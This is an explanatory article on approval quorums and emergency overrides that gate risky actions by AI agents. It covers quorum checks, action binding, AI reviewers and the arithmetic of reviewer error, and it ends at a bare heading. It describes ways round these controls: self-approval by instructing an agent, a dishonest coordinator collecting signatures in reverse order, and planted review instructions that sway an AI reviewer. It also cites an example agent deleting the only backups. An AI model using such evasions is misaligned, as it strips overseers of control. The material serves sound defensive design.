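# Approval Quorums and Emergency Overrides for Automated Actions

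## What approval quorums and emergency overrides are

An approval quorum is a rule that lets an automated action run only after a set number of different people have approved it. An emergency override lets the action run without those approvals when nobody can give them in time, and it leaves a record that other people examine afterwards. Both are older than AI, but they matter for AI agents (programs built on language models that act through other software) because companies now let agents send payments, change permissions and delete data.

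Suppose an AI agent manages a company's database server. One evening an engineer, Dana, tells the agent to keep the server's disk from filling up. At 3 a.m. the disk is nearly full, and the agent requests permission to delete a large copy of the live database that customers use. Company policy allows such a deletion only if two of three named engineers, Amir, Beth and Chen, approve it. Only Amir answers his phone. If the disk fills, the live database can't store anything new, but if the copy is the only sound backup, deleting it could do far more harm than an hour of downtime.

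The approval gate holds the agent's request until it has the required approvals. Amir, Beth and Chen form the roster, the list of people eligible to approve this class of action. The quorum is two of three (in general k-of-n, where at least k of n eligible people must approve the same action). Dana is the initiator because the agent acts on her behalf, so her approval would not count even if she were on the roster. Distinctness requires the approvers to be different humans, none of whom is the initiator, so two clicks from Amir count once. Action binding ties his approval to one exact action, so if the agent asks to delete a different copy ten minutes later, Amir has to approve again. Some gates add a veto, which would let Beth's refusal stop the deletion even if Amir and Chen approved it. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) turns roster,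 quorum, distinctness and action binding into checks that a program can run on digitally signed approvals. It is an individual proposal and has no formal status as a standard.

The deletion has only one of the two approvals it needs, so the gate still blocks it. Amir's remaining option is break-glass access, a separate emergency route that lets the deletion proceed without the normal approval and records that he used it. Each use of this route is called an override. In the morning, people who took no part in the override, such as Beth and a manager, hold an after-the-fact review. They ask whether there was an emergency, whether Amir deleted the right thing, and why nobody else answered the phone.

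Few actions need this level of approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists deletions, payments and permission changes among the actions that need fresh approval from the owner, while low-risk reads need only a log entry. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats the approval gate as a standard design pattern in which fixed rules block some actions, pass others automatically, and leave the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Limiting requests helps prevent approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many requests, most of them harmless. People approve mechanically when there are too many prompts, but with too few, the prompt may arrive after the irreversible step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists how to set the right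 number as an unresolved problem.

### Origins

The best-known quorum controls the launch of nuclear weapons. In the American Minuteman missile force, two officers crewed each launch control centre. Their launch switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys at once, and a launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Each officer had a padlock on the red metal box that held the keys, and the National Park Service says the crew had to undo both padlocks to reach the keys.

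The launch keys were twelve feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Separate logins don't guarantee that two people are involved, because if Amir has Beth's password, he can give both approvals himself. The missile officers also had a narrower job than Amir and Beth. Only the President could authorise a launch, and the officers checked that the order was genuine but had no say in whether it was wise. An engineer who approves a deletion is supposed to judge whether it should go ahead.

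Banking has its own version, called maker-checker or the "four eyes" principle, in which one employee (the maker, or initiator) enters a transaction and another (the checker) confirms it. The most common form of agent approval asks the user to confirm the agent's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator does this for actions with real-world consequences, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a similar step. These prompts can catch an agent's mistakes, but the user who confirms is usually the person who gave the instruction. The user is then both maker and checker, so the confirmation adds nothing towards a quorum.

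In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder stated the general principle for computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and called it separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. They credited the observation to R. Needham and gave bank safe-deposit boxes as a familiar example. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which brings in human judgment about whether the access is needed. The term describes an approval gate quite well, though it fell out of use.

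In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder discuss something close to the override, which they call compromise recording. They consider whether a mechanism that reliably records a breach can replace one that prevents it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving visible damage. They doubted that this would work well in computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record. The same doubt applies to break-glass access, which also relies on recording entry rather than preventing it. It is named after the pane over a fire alarm, which anyone can break but not without being noticed. The term was in use in medical computing by 2004, when the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass*, from a group of equipment makers' associations, described emergency access for operators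 who cannot complete the normal authentication or find that it is not working.

### Why a gate needs an emergency route

An approval gate can work as designed and still not help Amir at 3 a.m. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. Under this design, an approval request can end in approval, rejection or a timeout. A timeout either terminates the request or leaves it on hold, and the disk keeps filling in both cases. Schrock's rules are stricter because any missing or doubtful element means that no quorum exists, and his specification contains no emergency route. This strictness makes sense for the gate itself, because if silence opened it, an attacker would only have to keep the approvers from answering.

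Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, described the wider problem as static rules. Permissions seldom change, but conditions in health care and disaster management change by the minute, and an inflexible system may stall, harming people or causing other losses. They also complained that designers usually added break-glass overrides on top of existing access control without integrating them into the rules or the software that enforces them.

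Part of the 3 a.m. problem has cheaper remedies, such as a longer roster or a louder pager. These need care too. The documentation of one software tool, *Approval Workflows (Quorum)*, provides for a deadline after which the tool alerts an on-call person, but the alert goes out with the next vote after the deadline. If Amir votes before the deadline and nobody votes after him, nobody gets the alert. (The tool also has a veto of the kind described above: one rejection kills the proposal.)

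Where no emergency route exists, people tend to make one. The company may give Amir a standing privilege, a permanent right to delete databases alone. It is meant for emergencies, but he has it all the time, and so does anyone who steals his login. Or Beth may give Amir her password before she goes on holiday, which lets him give both required approvals himself.

The case about standing privileges rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, but there is some evidence from hospitals about shared credentials. In the interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, staff said that colleagues shared login details because they lacked time or had no computer at hand. Five members of the support team acknowledged the practice, but most interviewees denied doing it themselves, and the researchers never observed it. The survey in *The role of undergraduate medical students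 training in respect for patient confidentiality* provides more direct evidence. It found that 59.2% of the medical students who responded (145 people) had opened patients' electronic records with a means of authentication that a health professional had supplied. These results show that people lend credentials in a setting with strict rules against it, but neither compares places with and without an emergency route, so they don't show how much of the lending a good break-glass route would stop.

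The override route must be separate from both the gate and the agent. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do to computer infrastructure, makes break-glass a separate human path for events such as network outages, with its own authentication and policy. Every override triggers an alert and is recorded in a permanent ledger, and the agent has no access to the emergency credentials. Hospital record systems have similar safeguards. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), a user must authenticate again and give a specific reason before opening a restricted chart, and security or compliance staff monitor each access.

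### How overrides come to replace approvals

Silent substitution means that overrides replace normal approval without anyone having decided that they should. If the company announces that database copies no longer need a second approver, it has changed its policy openly, though perhaps foolishly. The obvious warning sign of silent substitution is a high override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by all gated actions that went ahead, for one class of action over one period. If 40 deletions go ahead in three months and two are overrides, the rate is 5%. If 30 are overrides, the rate is 75%, and the two-of-three rule no longer describes how most deletions are approved.

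The most obvious reason for overusing overrides is speed. If collecting two approvals takes forty minutes and an override takes one typed sentence, engineers will learn to use the override, and Amir may use it even at three in the afternoon. Similarly, nurses in hospitals can override automated dispensing cabinets to take a medicine before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, covers several studies of needlessly frequent overrides, including one that connected queues at the cabinet with more workarounds. It also reports confusion about which overrides the rules allowed, so impatience doesn't fully explain the overuse. An organisation's own policy can also cause overuse, and a warning that staff see on every chart no longer marks an exception. Henry (2025), in *Myth or fact?*,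 reports that some health organisations require break-the-glass for all patients, although its purpose is to protect particular records from snooping colleagues.

Overrides can also be recorded as ordinary approvals. The software that carries out the deletion may have only one status that lets an action run, "approved", and log Amir's override under it. *Approval Workflows (Quorum)* describes an emergency call named "approve-all", which only administrators can make while a quorum rule is active. Whether someone reading the log later could tell it from a real quorum depends on what else the tool records. The nearest figures come from drug-safety warnings in two Saudi hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff who overrode a warning chose "physician approved override" from a menu of reasons in 43.3% of cases, about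 1.8 million times, and chose no reason in another 37.7%. These were on-screen warnings, not access gates, and a physician surely had approved in many cases, but the menu entry alone doesn't distinguish those cases from ones in which a busy person picked the most convenient option.

A temporary exception can also become permanent because nobody withdraws it. After a third bad night, the company exempts the agent's deletions from the gate until a bigger disk arrives. The disk arrives, but the exemption stays because removing it is no one's job. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* found similar neglect in access to clinical trial files. Sites generally did not take people off the access list once a trial was complete, and often had no defined process for changing passwords when staff left. The parallel is loose because that access was routine, not granted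 for an emergency.

The override rate shows only the first of these. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 deletions lacked a quorum. If Amir openly used the break-glass route each time, the rate is 75%. If the log lists all 30 as "approved", the rate is zero. If an old exemption covers the 30, they no longer count as gated actions, so they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate for the remaining ten is also zero.

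### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about quorums and overrides support different conclusions. Specifications and calculations show what a gate would refuse if its assumptions hold. Schrock himself warns that a satisfied quorum does not prove that the approvers understood the action, or rule out that they colluded. Engineering tests show whether a gate blocks what it should. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) the gate stopped every unapproved high-risk request, but a random draw stood in for the human approver, so the test could not measure the quality of human judgment. Laws and industry standards establish what organisations must do, which may differ from what they actually do. Controlled experiments can measure judgment directly. Participants in one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved 96 of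 the 238 overreaching agent actions they were prompted about (40.3%), though people in an experiment have less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Records of deployed systems show how often people override, but rarely whether they had good reason. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access, together opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records, but the count does not separate emergencies from convenience. Case reports can trace step by step how a particular failure happened, but they do not show how common it is.

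## How a quorum counts distinct people

In the database example, two of three named people must approve. A gate can only count clicks, accounts or cryptographic keys, so it miscounts people when one person controls two of them or several people share one.

### Approvals, accounts and keys

Counting approvals alone is the weakest method, because one person can approve twice. Having several approval rules can leave the same problem if one person can satisfy them all. *Allow distinct approvers for merge rules*, a feature request to the code-hosting company GitLab, describes a team that wanted one person to review a change's code and a different person to review whether it worked. The team enforced this by hand and asked for a setting that would stop one reviewer from satisfying both rules.

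Counting accounts is better, but people and accounts do not match one to one. If Amir has both an everyday account and an administrator account on the roster, he can meet a two-person quorum by himself. If Beth and Chen share an on-call account, their two approvals count as one, and the log cannot show who gave them. Service accounts belong to programs, and anyone who controls a program can act through its account. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, developer documentation on the accounts of AI agents, warns that when several features share a service account, the same user might appear both to create a change and to review it.

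A cryptographic key that never leaves a phone is harder to lend than a password, but Amir could still register one phone's key under both his own name and Beth's, or he could own two phones. Some systems split a secret key into three pieces, any two of which can rebuild it. This resembles a two-of-three quorum, but Schrock forbids calling it a human quorum under his rules. Rebuilding the key proves only that enough pieces were combined. One person may have held two of them, and it's possible that no one read the request.

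Making a request through an AI agent can hide self-approval. If Amir tells an agent to free some disk space and then approves the deletion it requests, the log lists the agent as the requester and Amir as the approver, even though Amir started the task.

### The EP-QUORUM test

EP-QUORUM, Schrock's specification from the previous section, defines the comparisons a gate has to make. Version 04, dated 6 September 2026, is an individual draft from Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts the draft but has not endorsed it.

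The test starts from a policy. For the database, the policy would let any two of Amir, Beth and Chen approve a deletion, each in the role of database engineer, and would require their approvals to fall within 15 minutes of each other, the draft's default. The gate must get this policy from a source it already trusts. Otherwise, whoever submits the approvals could also submit a roster of their friends.

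Each approver's device signs a short record that includes a hash of the request. A hash is a code computed from data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. The gate then runs ten checks and rejects the set of approvals as soon as one check fails.

1. The policy is complete: it has a recognised mode (ordered or unordered), a threshold of at least one, and a roster with somebody on it.
2. Every signature is genuine. Approvers sign with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, and the device must report that it checked who was using it, for example by asking for a PIN. One bad signature sinks the whole set, even if two good ones remain.
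3. Every signed record contains the hash of the same action.
4. Every approver is on the roster in the role they claim. A genuine signature from an engineer outside the roster does not help.
5. No approver's identifier appears twice, and no approver is the initiator.
6. No key appears twice, whatever names go with it.
7. The set contains at least the required number of approvals, here two.
8. If the policy is ordered, the approvals follow the order of the roster and their stated times increase.
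9. If the policy also demands proof of that order, each approval contains a valid link to the one before it.
10. Every approval's stated time is within the window that began with the first.

The database policy is unordered, so the two checks on order do not apply. The table shows how four sets of approvals would fare if the agent had asked to delete copy A.

| Approvals submitted | Result | Reason |
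|---|---|---|
| Amir at 3:04 and Beth at 3:11, each with their own phone, both for copy A | Passes | Two identifiers, two keys, one action, seven minutes apart |
| Amir at 3:04 from his phone and at 3:06 from his laptop, both for copy A | Fails | Amir's identifier appears twice |
| "Amir" at 3:04 and "Beth" at 3:05, both for copy A, after someone registered Amir's phone under both names | Fails | The same key appears twice |
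| Amir at 3:04 for copy A and Chen at 3:09 for copy B | Fails | Chen's record contains the hash of a different action |

Comparing keys catches a crude false identity, where one person uses the same key under two names. But if Amir registers a second phone under Beth's name, the set has two identifiers and two keys, so it passes.

A policy can also turn off the comparison of identifiers. Amir could then sign from his phone and his laptop and count as two approvers, because the keys differ. This option seems to conflict with the draft's design goal that one human must not fill two places. The comparison is on by default, and a company that wants distinct people should leave it on.

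A coordinating program screens each approval as it arrives and keeps out any that fail. The system that will delete the data then repeats the full test, because the coordinator may not be trustworthy. The early screen compares identifiers but not keys, so the set with Amir's phone under two names would pass the screen and fail only in the final test.

Schrock treats a signed refusal as final and as evidence that the executing system can weigh, but none of the ten checks tests for one, so a refusal does not prevent a quorum. A company that wants Chen's refusal to stop a deletion that Amir and Beth have approved should write that veto into its own rules.

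### What an approval covers

Two people's approvals should count toward a quorum only if both people approved the same action. Action binding ensures this. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes how it works for a single approval. The agent's request becomes a small structured file that lists the type of action, the target, the parameters (such as an amount of money), the initiator, the policy and the time of the request. A program converts the file to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and computes its hash. If the agent changes the target from copy A to copy B, the hash changes and the old approval no longer matches. A second request to delete copy A also has a new hash if its time is different.

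Besides this hash, the record that Amir signs includes a hash of the exact policy version, so an approval given under a two-of-three rule cannot satisfy a later rule. The record also names the system that may act on the approval and includes an expiry time and a single-use random number. In the format meant for use before an action runs, all approvals for one attempt share a second random number, so an attacker can't combine Amir's approval from a failed attempt with Beth's from a new one.

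To guarantee that an approval is used only once, the executing system has to keep a live record of the approvals it has already used. Someone who has only the signed file can check that Amir signed it, but not whether a second system has also acted on it.

Amir may also sign something different from what he reads. A screen could show "remove temporary files" while his phone signs the deletion of a backup. Schrock requires the signing software to build its description from the request file itself, not from a separate summary, but the basic test can't confirm that it did. An optional addition puts a hash of the displayed text into the signed record, which helps if the gate trusts the software that produced the display.

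On GitHub, programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and a project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a change into the main version. But a pull request can change after people have approved it. Suppose Amir and Beth approve Dana's change, and Dana then adds ten lines. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can choose to cancel earlier approvals when new code alters the change, in which case Amir and Beth would both have to look again. This optional setting is a form of action binding in the sense used here.

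A weaker option keeps earlier approvals, but someone other than the person who last pushed code (uploaded it to the pull request) must approve that push. If Beth approves Dana's ten lines, the project still counts two approvals, although Amir never saw the final version. The option does prevent a reviewer such as Amir from pushing code and then giving the required approval for it himself. GitHub presents this option as a compromise for complicated changes with many reviews, and recommends cancelling old approvals if a project is worried about someone slipping unapproved content into an approved pull request. Administrators are exempt from all these rules unless the project chooses otherwise.

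GitHub also used to let approvals add up across pull requests, so people could get code into a protected branch without any one pull request having the approvals it needed. In the database example, this would be like adding Amir's approval of one deletion request to Chen's approval of another. GitHub ended this with the changes described in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

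### Approvals signed in reverse order

EP-QUORUM has an ordered mode for policies that require approvals in a set order. A company might want a senior engineer to sign only after a junior one has checked the details, so that the senior approval also covers the junior's work. This mode is a poor fit for the night-time deletion, because an ordered two-of-three policy accepts only the first two people on the roster, in that order. If Beth is second and doesn't answer, Chen can't take her place.

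Up to version 03, the draft claimed to prove that one approver had followed another. Each approver's record contained a hash of the previous approver's record, which formed a chain. The hash covered the text that the previous approver was going to sign, but not the signature. That left a simple way round it. Suppose the policy requires Amir, then Beth, then Chen. A dishonest coordinator could do the following:

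1. Write Amir's record and compute its hash.
2. Write Beth's record with that hash in it, and then Chen's record with the hash of Beth's.
3. Collect the signatures backwards, from Chen, then Beth, then Amir.
4. Present the three approvals in the order of the roster.

Every signature would be genuine and every link would match. The stated times would not reveal the trick either, because the coordinator prepared the text that contains them. Chen might have been meant to check the other two, yet he would have signed before either of them.

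In version 04, Schrock makes each link depend on the previous approver's completed approval, including the signature:

$$\text{link} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{label} \,\|\, 0 \,\|\, \text{complete signed approval})$$

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, the label identifies this version of the chain, 0 is a single zero byte, and the bars join the pieces together. If nobody can forge signatures or break the hash function, nobody can compute the link until the previous approver has signed, so Beth's record cannot exist in its final form before Amir signs.

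The repair shows that Beth's approval depended on Amir's, but not when either of them signed or whether Beth looked at what Amir had approved. For an old chain to qualify, the approvers have to sign again, because changing its label is not enough. A company may still accept the old signatures under a policy that makes no claim about order.

The evidence for the repair is also limited. The draft's test cases now include chains signed in reverse, and three reference programs, in JavaScript, Python and Go, must agree on every case. But one team maintains all three programs in one repository, so a shared misunderstanding could affect all of them. Schrock acknowledges this risk and claims no formal proof of the new chain. His earlier formal models covered a fixed two-of-two case.

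### Initiators who work through an agent

EP-QUORUM rejects an approver who is also the initiator, but unlike this reference, Schrock defines the initiator as whatever proposes the action, typically an AI agent. The check therefore compares the agent's identifier with those of the approvers, and it finds no match because the approvers are human. Dana cannot approve the deletion she set in motion, but only because she is not on the roster. Amir is on the roster, so on a night when he gives the instruction, his approval counts as one of the two, and all ten checks pass with only one independent person involved.

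To close this gap, the gate needs a record of who instructed the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a token that could carry this information. An agent acting for a user presents the token, which names them both, and the tools it calls allow only what both may do. This is meant to stop users from getting an agent to do what they may not do themselves. An approval gate could also use the token to remove the user from the roster for that request. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it offers no evidence on how often the user's name would be preserved through a long chain of agents and tools.

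GitHub applies the stricter rule to its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which can write code and open a pull request on a user's behalf. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a user approves a pull request they obtained this way, their approval won't count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. When an agent runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes its work to the person who created the schedule, and that person can't approve it either.

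The rule covers the user who asked the agent to create the pull request, but it is less clear when a reviewer tells the agent to amend a pull request that somebody else opened. If Beth does this to Dana's change and then approves the result, she is partly approving work she requested, but GitHub's wording does not cover her.

GitLab reaches the same result in a different way. Its agents act through service accounts, but GitLab tells its developers always to record the human as the author of a merge request (its name for a pull request). By default, GitLab stops authors from approving their own work, but if the agent's account were the author, the person behind it could approve. For the same reason, GitLab also records the human as the committer, the person who added the code to the project's history. This works only if the project has chosen to bar committers from approving.

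The method works only if there is a human to record. When an agent starts without a person's request, GitLab records the service account as both author and committer. The ban on self-approval then excludes no person, so the engineer who set up the automation could apparently approve what it produces. GitHub handles this case better by treating the schedule's creator as the initiator.

### Whether an AI reviewer can fill a place

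Until recently, AI reviewers on GitHub could comment on a change but not approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that an approval from its AI reviewer can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on and choose which files the AI may approve, and the AI's approval lapses when someone adds new code. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic AI reviews to pull requests that bots write, including those from its own coding agent.

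Together these features could leave very little human checking. Suppose a project requires one approval and has turned the feature on. Dana asks the coding agent for a change, and her own approval doesn't count. If the AI reviewer's approval satisfies the requirement for another reviewer, she can merge the change without a second person seeing it. GitHub does require a human to review and merge what its coding agent writes, but Dana can be that human. If the project required two approvals, the AI's would count as one, leaving one independent human reviewer where the rule appears to require two.

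An AI reviewer may also take its instructions from the person whose work it is reviewing. GitHub says Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the version of the code under review, so people can test new instructions before merging them. If the AI's approval counts toward the quorum, someone could add a sentence to the instructions that makes approval more likely, then have the AI review the code under them. Administrators can reduce this risk by keeping the instruction files off the list of files the AI may approve.

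The definition of distinctness used here requires human approvers, so an AI reviewer cannot count toward a quorum. One practical reason for this requirement is that a quorum produces the names of people who can explain their decision and bear its consequences, and software can do neither. Another is that an AI reviewer may share a model or supplier with the agent whose work it reviews, so the two could make the same mistake.

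He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, take the opposite approach and build a quorum entirely from AI reviewers, which they call validators. They argue that human review is too slow for agents that manage cloud systems and too prone to approval fatigue. In one of their examples, which is similar to the database example, an agent that has to keep disk use below 80% finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It assumes the folder holds backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which were the only usable restore points. Permission and syntax rules would not have stopped it, because the agent was allowed to delete files and the command's syntax was correct.

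In their design, the agent submits its proposed action along with the observations and tool results that led to it. The system then selects several validators with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and different underlying models. Each validator works in isolation, cannot change anything, and votes for or against. The votes do not count equally. Each validator $i$ has a weight $w_i$ for its expertise and a score $c_i$ for how reliable its vote is likely to be, which the system bases on past performance and not on the model's own confidence. The weighted approvals have to reach a threshold:

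$$\sum_{i \text{ approves}} w_i c_i \ge \tau(R)$$

The threshold $\tau$ rises with $R$, a score between 0 and 1 for how much harm the action could do. He and Yu base $R$ on the worst single aspect of the action (its reach combined with the privileges it needs, its irreversibility, or the sensitivity of the data), not an average. A permanent deletion therefore scores high even if the data is not confidential. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further. A validator in a critical role can also veto the action by voting against it with a high enough score.

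He and Yu address a similar problem with validators that run on models. Five copies of one model have five identities and five keys, but they may all misread "active" in the same way. The design therefore measures the correlation between two validators' failures and keeps them out of the same quorum if it is too high. The limit gets stricter as the possible harm rises. If two validators use the same model and there is no good evidence that they fail independently, the system assumes a high correlation, up to complete dependence. Two engineers who trained together or rely on the same dashboard can also share a blind spot, but this is rarely measured in human quorums.

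He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios they created, modelled on changes to cloud systems. A single AI validator approved 18.5% of unsafe actions, while the quorum approved 0.3%. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are the ones a company would most want a person to decide. He and Yu also acknowledge that hidden instructions in the material under review could influence the validators, and they do not claim that approval guarantees an action is safe.

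One part of their design would improve a human quorum too. Each vote contains a hash of the evidence and a counter that goes up whenever the system changes, so an approval lapses if the situation changes. EP-QUORUM ties an approval only to the request. If the company's other backup fails two minutes after Amir and Beth approve the deletion of copy A, the request hasn't changed, so their approvals remain valid until they expire. He and Yu suggest separate counters for separate parts of the system, so that unrelated changes don't cancel approvals.

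The two kinds of quorum can work together if the AI adds a check rather than replacing a person. The company could keep its rule that two of three engineers must approve a deletion, and let an AI reviewer block deletions but not approve them. An attacker who manipulated the AI could then remove that safeguard but could not supply a missing approval. However, the AI's mistaken refusals would delay some legitimate deletions, which matters when a disk is filling up.

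### What a satisfied quorum leaves open

The count depends on the list that connects keys to people. Schrock leaves proof of identity outside his specification and relies on whoever runs the directory of approvers to say which key belongs to whom. If one administrator can add entries alone, that administrator can register a second phone as "Beth" and pass every check. Changes to the directory and the roster therefore need a control at least as strong as the gate. Someone also has to keep the directory current, because an auditor can check old approvals offline but can't tell from them whether Chen has since left the company or lost his phone.

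Even a perfect directory would not show why two people approved. Amir and Beth may have agreed in advance to destroy the backup, or someone may have threatened them both. As Schrock points out, there would still be a signed record of who approved, which may deter some people and will help an investigation.

A signature also doesn't show that the approver understood the request. A dishonest coordinator could describe the deletion to Amir as routine and to Beth as urgent, and both signatures would be valid. Schrock recommends that gates flag differences between the records that approvers signed, and that under important ordered policies each approver see what the previous ones decided. He also suggests recording when each person received, opened and approved the request. If Beth approved two seconds after opening it, the company has good reason to doubt that she read it. A long gap is weak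 evidence that she read it, since she may have left the request open while doing something else. The coordinator supplies these times, so they need protection from tampering too.

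## What extra approvers gain and cost

Suppose the gate counts correctly, so that two approvals really do come from two people. How many dangerous deletions does the extra person stop, and how often will that person be unreachable? The calculations below start from three assumptions:

- A reviewer who sees a dangerous request refuses it 13.6% of the time.
- A person on the roster answers in time with probability 0.7.
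- An attacker controls any given approver's account with probability 1%.

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which tested people reviewing commands alone. The other two figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations also assume that people act independently, so knowing what one person does doesn't help predict what another will do. The results follow from these assumptions and don't show how engineers behave.

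### Two reviewers who must agree

If Amir refuses 13.6% of dangerous deletions, he approves the other 86.4%. Under a two-of-two rule, a dangerous deletion goes ahead only if Amir and Beth both approve it, which happens with probability 0.864 × 0.864 = 0.746. Together they stop 25.4% of dangerous deletions, nearly twice as many as Amir stops alone, but about three in four still go ahead.

Independence is a generous assumption here. Amir and Beth read the same description of the request, probably trust the same dashboard, and may both be half asleep. A correlation measures how far their verdicts go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). With a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both approve is

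$$0.864^2 + \rho \times 0.864 \times 0.136$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the probability that both approve a dangerous deletion is 0.805, so the pair stops only 19.5% of them. Once Amir has approved a dangerous deletion, the probability that Beth approves it too is 93.2%, up from 86.4%.

Safety engineers at nuclear plants have an equivalent calculation. THERP, a method for estimating human error that dates from 1983, has five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. At "high dependence", a second action that would fail with probability $e$ on its own fails with probability $(1+e)/2$ after a first failure. Putting in 0.864 gives 0.932, the same figure as above. The other levels work in the same way:

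| THERP level | Equivalent correlation | Dangerous deletions that two reviewers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25.4% |
| Low | 0.05 | 24.8% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 23.7% |
| High | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 13.6% |

These levels are conventions, though. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and that the field has used them unchanged for over four decades. Their preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and none concerns two people reviewing the same request, so a company that wants to know its own correlation will have to measure it.

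### Why two of three can be weaker than one

The company's actual rule is two of three. This sounds stricter than a single reviewer, but without a veto it is much weaker. If Beth refuses and Amir and Chen approve, the deletion goes ahead, so at least two of the three have to refuse to stop it:

$$3 \times 0.136^2 \times 0.864 + 0.136^3 = 0.050$$

The gate stops about 5% of dangerous deletions, while Amir alone would stop 13.6%.

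Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each of $n$ people approves a request with probability $p$, and the rule needs $k$ approvals, the request passes with probability

$$h(k,n,p) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Raising $k$ with the roster fixed makes any request, good or bad, less likely to pass. Adding people to the roster without changing $k$ has the opposite effect, because more people might say yes. A two-of-five rule without a veto stops only 0.15% of dangerous deletions.

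The gate is weak because these reviewers rarely refuse. A two-of-three rule stops more dangerous requests than a lone reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of them. Reviewers who each caught 80% would together stop 90%. Correlation also has the opposite effect here. If all three reviewers share one verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, the gate stops 9.3% of dangerous requests, up from 5%, because refusals then tend to arrive together and a single refusal doesn't block a request.

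A veto lets a single refusal block the action, but only if it arrives before the gate opens. If the gate waits for all three answers, it stops $1 - 0.864^3$, or 35.5%. If it opens at the second approval, the first two people to answer decide, and it stops 25.4%, the same as two of two. The 25.4% figure assumes that how quickly people answer is unrelated to how carefully they check. If Chen is slow because he is checking whether the copy is the only sound backup, his refusal may arrive after the deletion.

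Vetoes also block deletions that should go ahead. The table adds the assumptions that each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of sound requests and that all reviewers respond.

| Rule | Dangerous requests stopped | Sound requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| 2-of-2 | 25.4% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3, no veto | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 2-of-5, no veto | 0.15% | under 0.001% |
| 2-of-3 or 2-of-5 with a veto, opening at the second approval | 25.4% | 5.9% |
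| 2-of-3 with a veto, waiting for all three | 35.5% | 8.7% |

If any approver can veto an action, adding approvers no longer weakens the check, provided the gate opens at the second approval. Five people can then be available to approve without letting the agent keep asking until two of them agree.

Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if it accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. A gate without a veto works similarly after the first approval. Once Amir has approved a request under two-of-five, the agent needs only one more yes from the other four approvers. A dangerous request is then blocked only if all four refuse, which happens about three times in 10,000.

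An agent can also ask the same people again, since a refusal tied to one request's hash does not apply to the next request. If the rule is two-of-two and Amir and Beth judge each attempt afresh, the chance that they stop three attempts in a row is $0.254^3$, or 1.6%. A veto should therefore cover the same deletion for some period, however often the agent resubmits it, until the person who refused withdraws it or someone with the authority to overrule it does so on the record.

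Whether the extra caution is worth the blocked work depends on what is at stake. Sah and Stiglitz summarise this in one number:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{share of requests that are dangerous} \times \text{loss from each}}{\text{share that are sound} \times \text{gain from each}}$$

For a given roster, the best $k$ is the one where neither adding nor dropping a required approval would raise the expected benefit. Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is dangerous, three people always answer, and their error rates are those in the table. If a wrong deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a sound one does good, $\beta$ is about 1 and the company should require all three approvals. If the ratio is 100, two approvals are best. If it is 10, the reviewers' mistaken refusals do more harm than their correct refusals prevent, and the company should drop the gate for that class of action.

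### Reaching approvers in time

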